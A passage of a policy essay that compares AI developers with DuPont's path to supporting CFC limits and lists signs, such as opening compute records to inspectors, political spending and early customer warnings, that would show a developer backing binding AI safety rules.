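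The Alliance announced its support for international controls before DuPont did. A trade group such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association might also move first by accepting a federal law that let stricter state laws stand. According to Broadband Breakfast, it was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July. DuPont officials also prepared their customers beforehand, so a developer preparing for limits might start telling businesses to expect slower releases and longer support for older models.

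A leading developer would also want to know what its rivals were doing. If it opened its computing records and unreleased models to outside inspectors, and pressed for the same requirement on its American and Chinese competitors, it would help create the counterpart of the CFC production figures. A limit can't be enforced without such figures, and a company that doesn't want a limit has little reason to help produce them.

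Political spending is another indicator of whether a developer would back binding rules. American industry's silence in May 1987 weakened the officials who opposed the treaty. If developers and their executives stopped funding candidates and committees that oppose AI safety laws, legislators would notice before any formal statement appeared.

Larger safety research budgets would be a poor early sign that an AI developer will back binding rules, since DuPont sharply increased its spending on substitutes only in 1988, after the treaty had created a market for them. General calls for national or international rules are an even weaker sign, since DuPont made such calls for six years before it supported a limit on CFCs.
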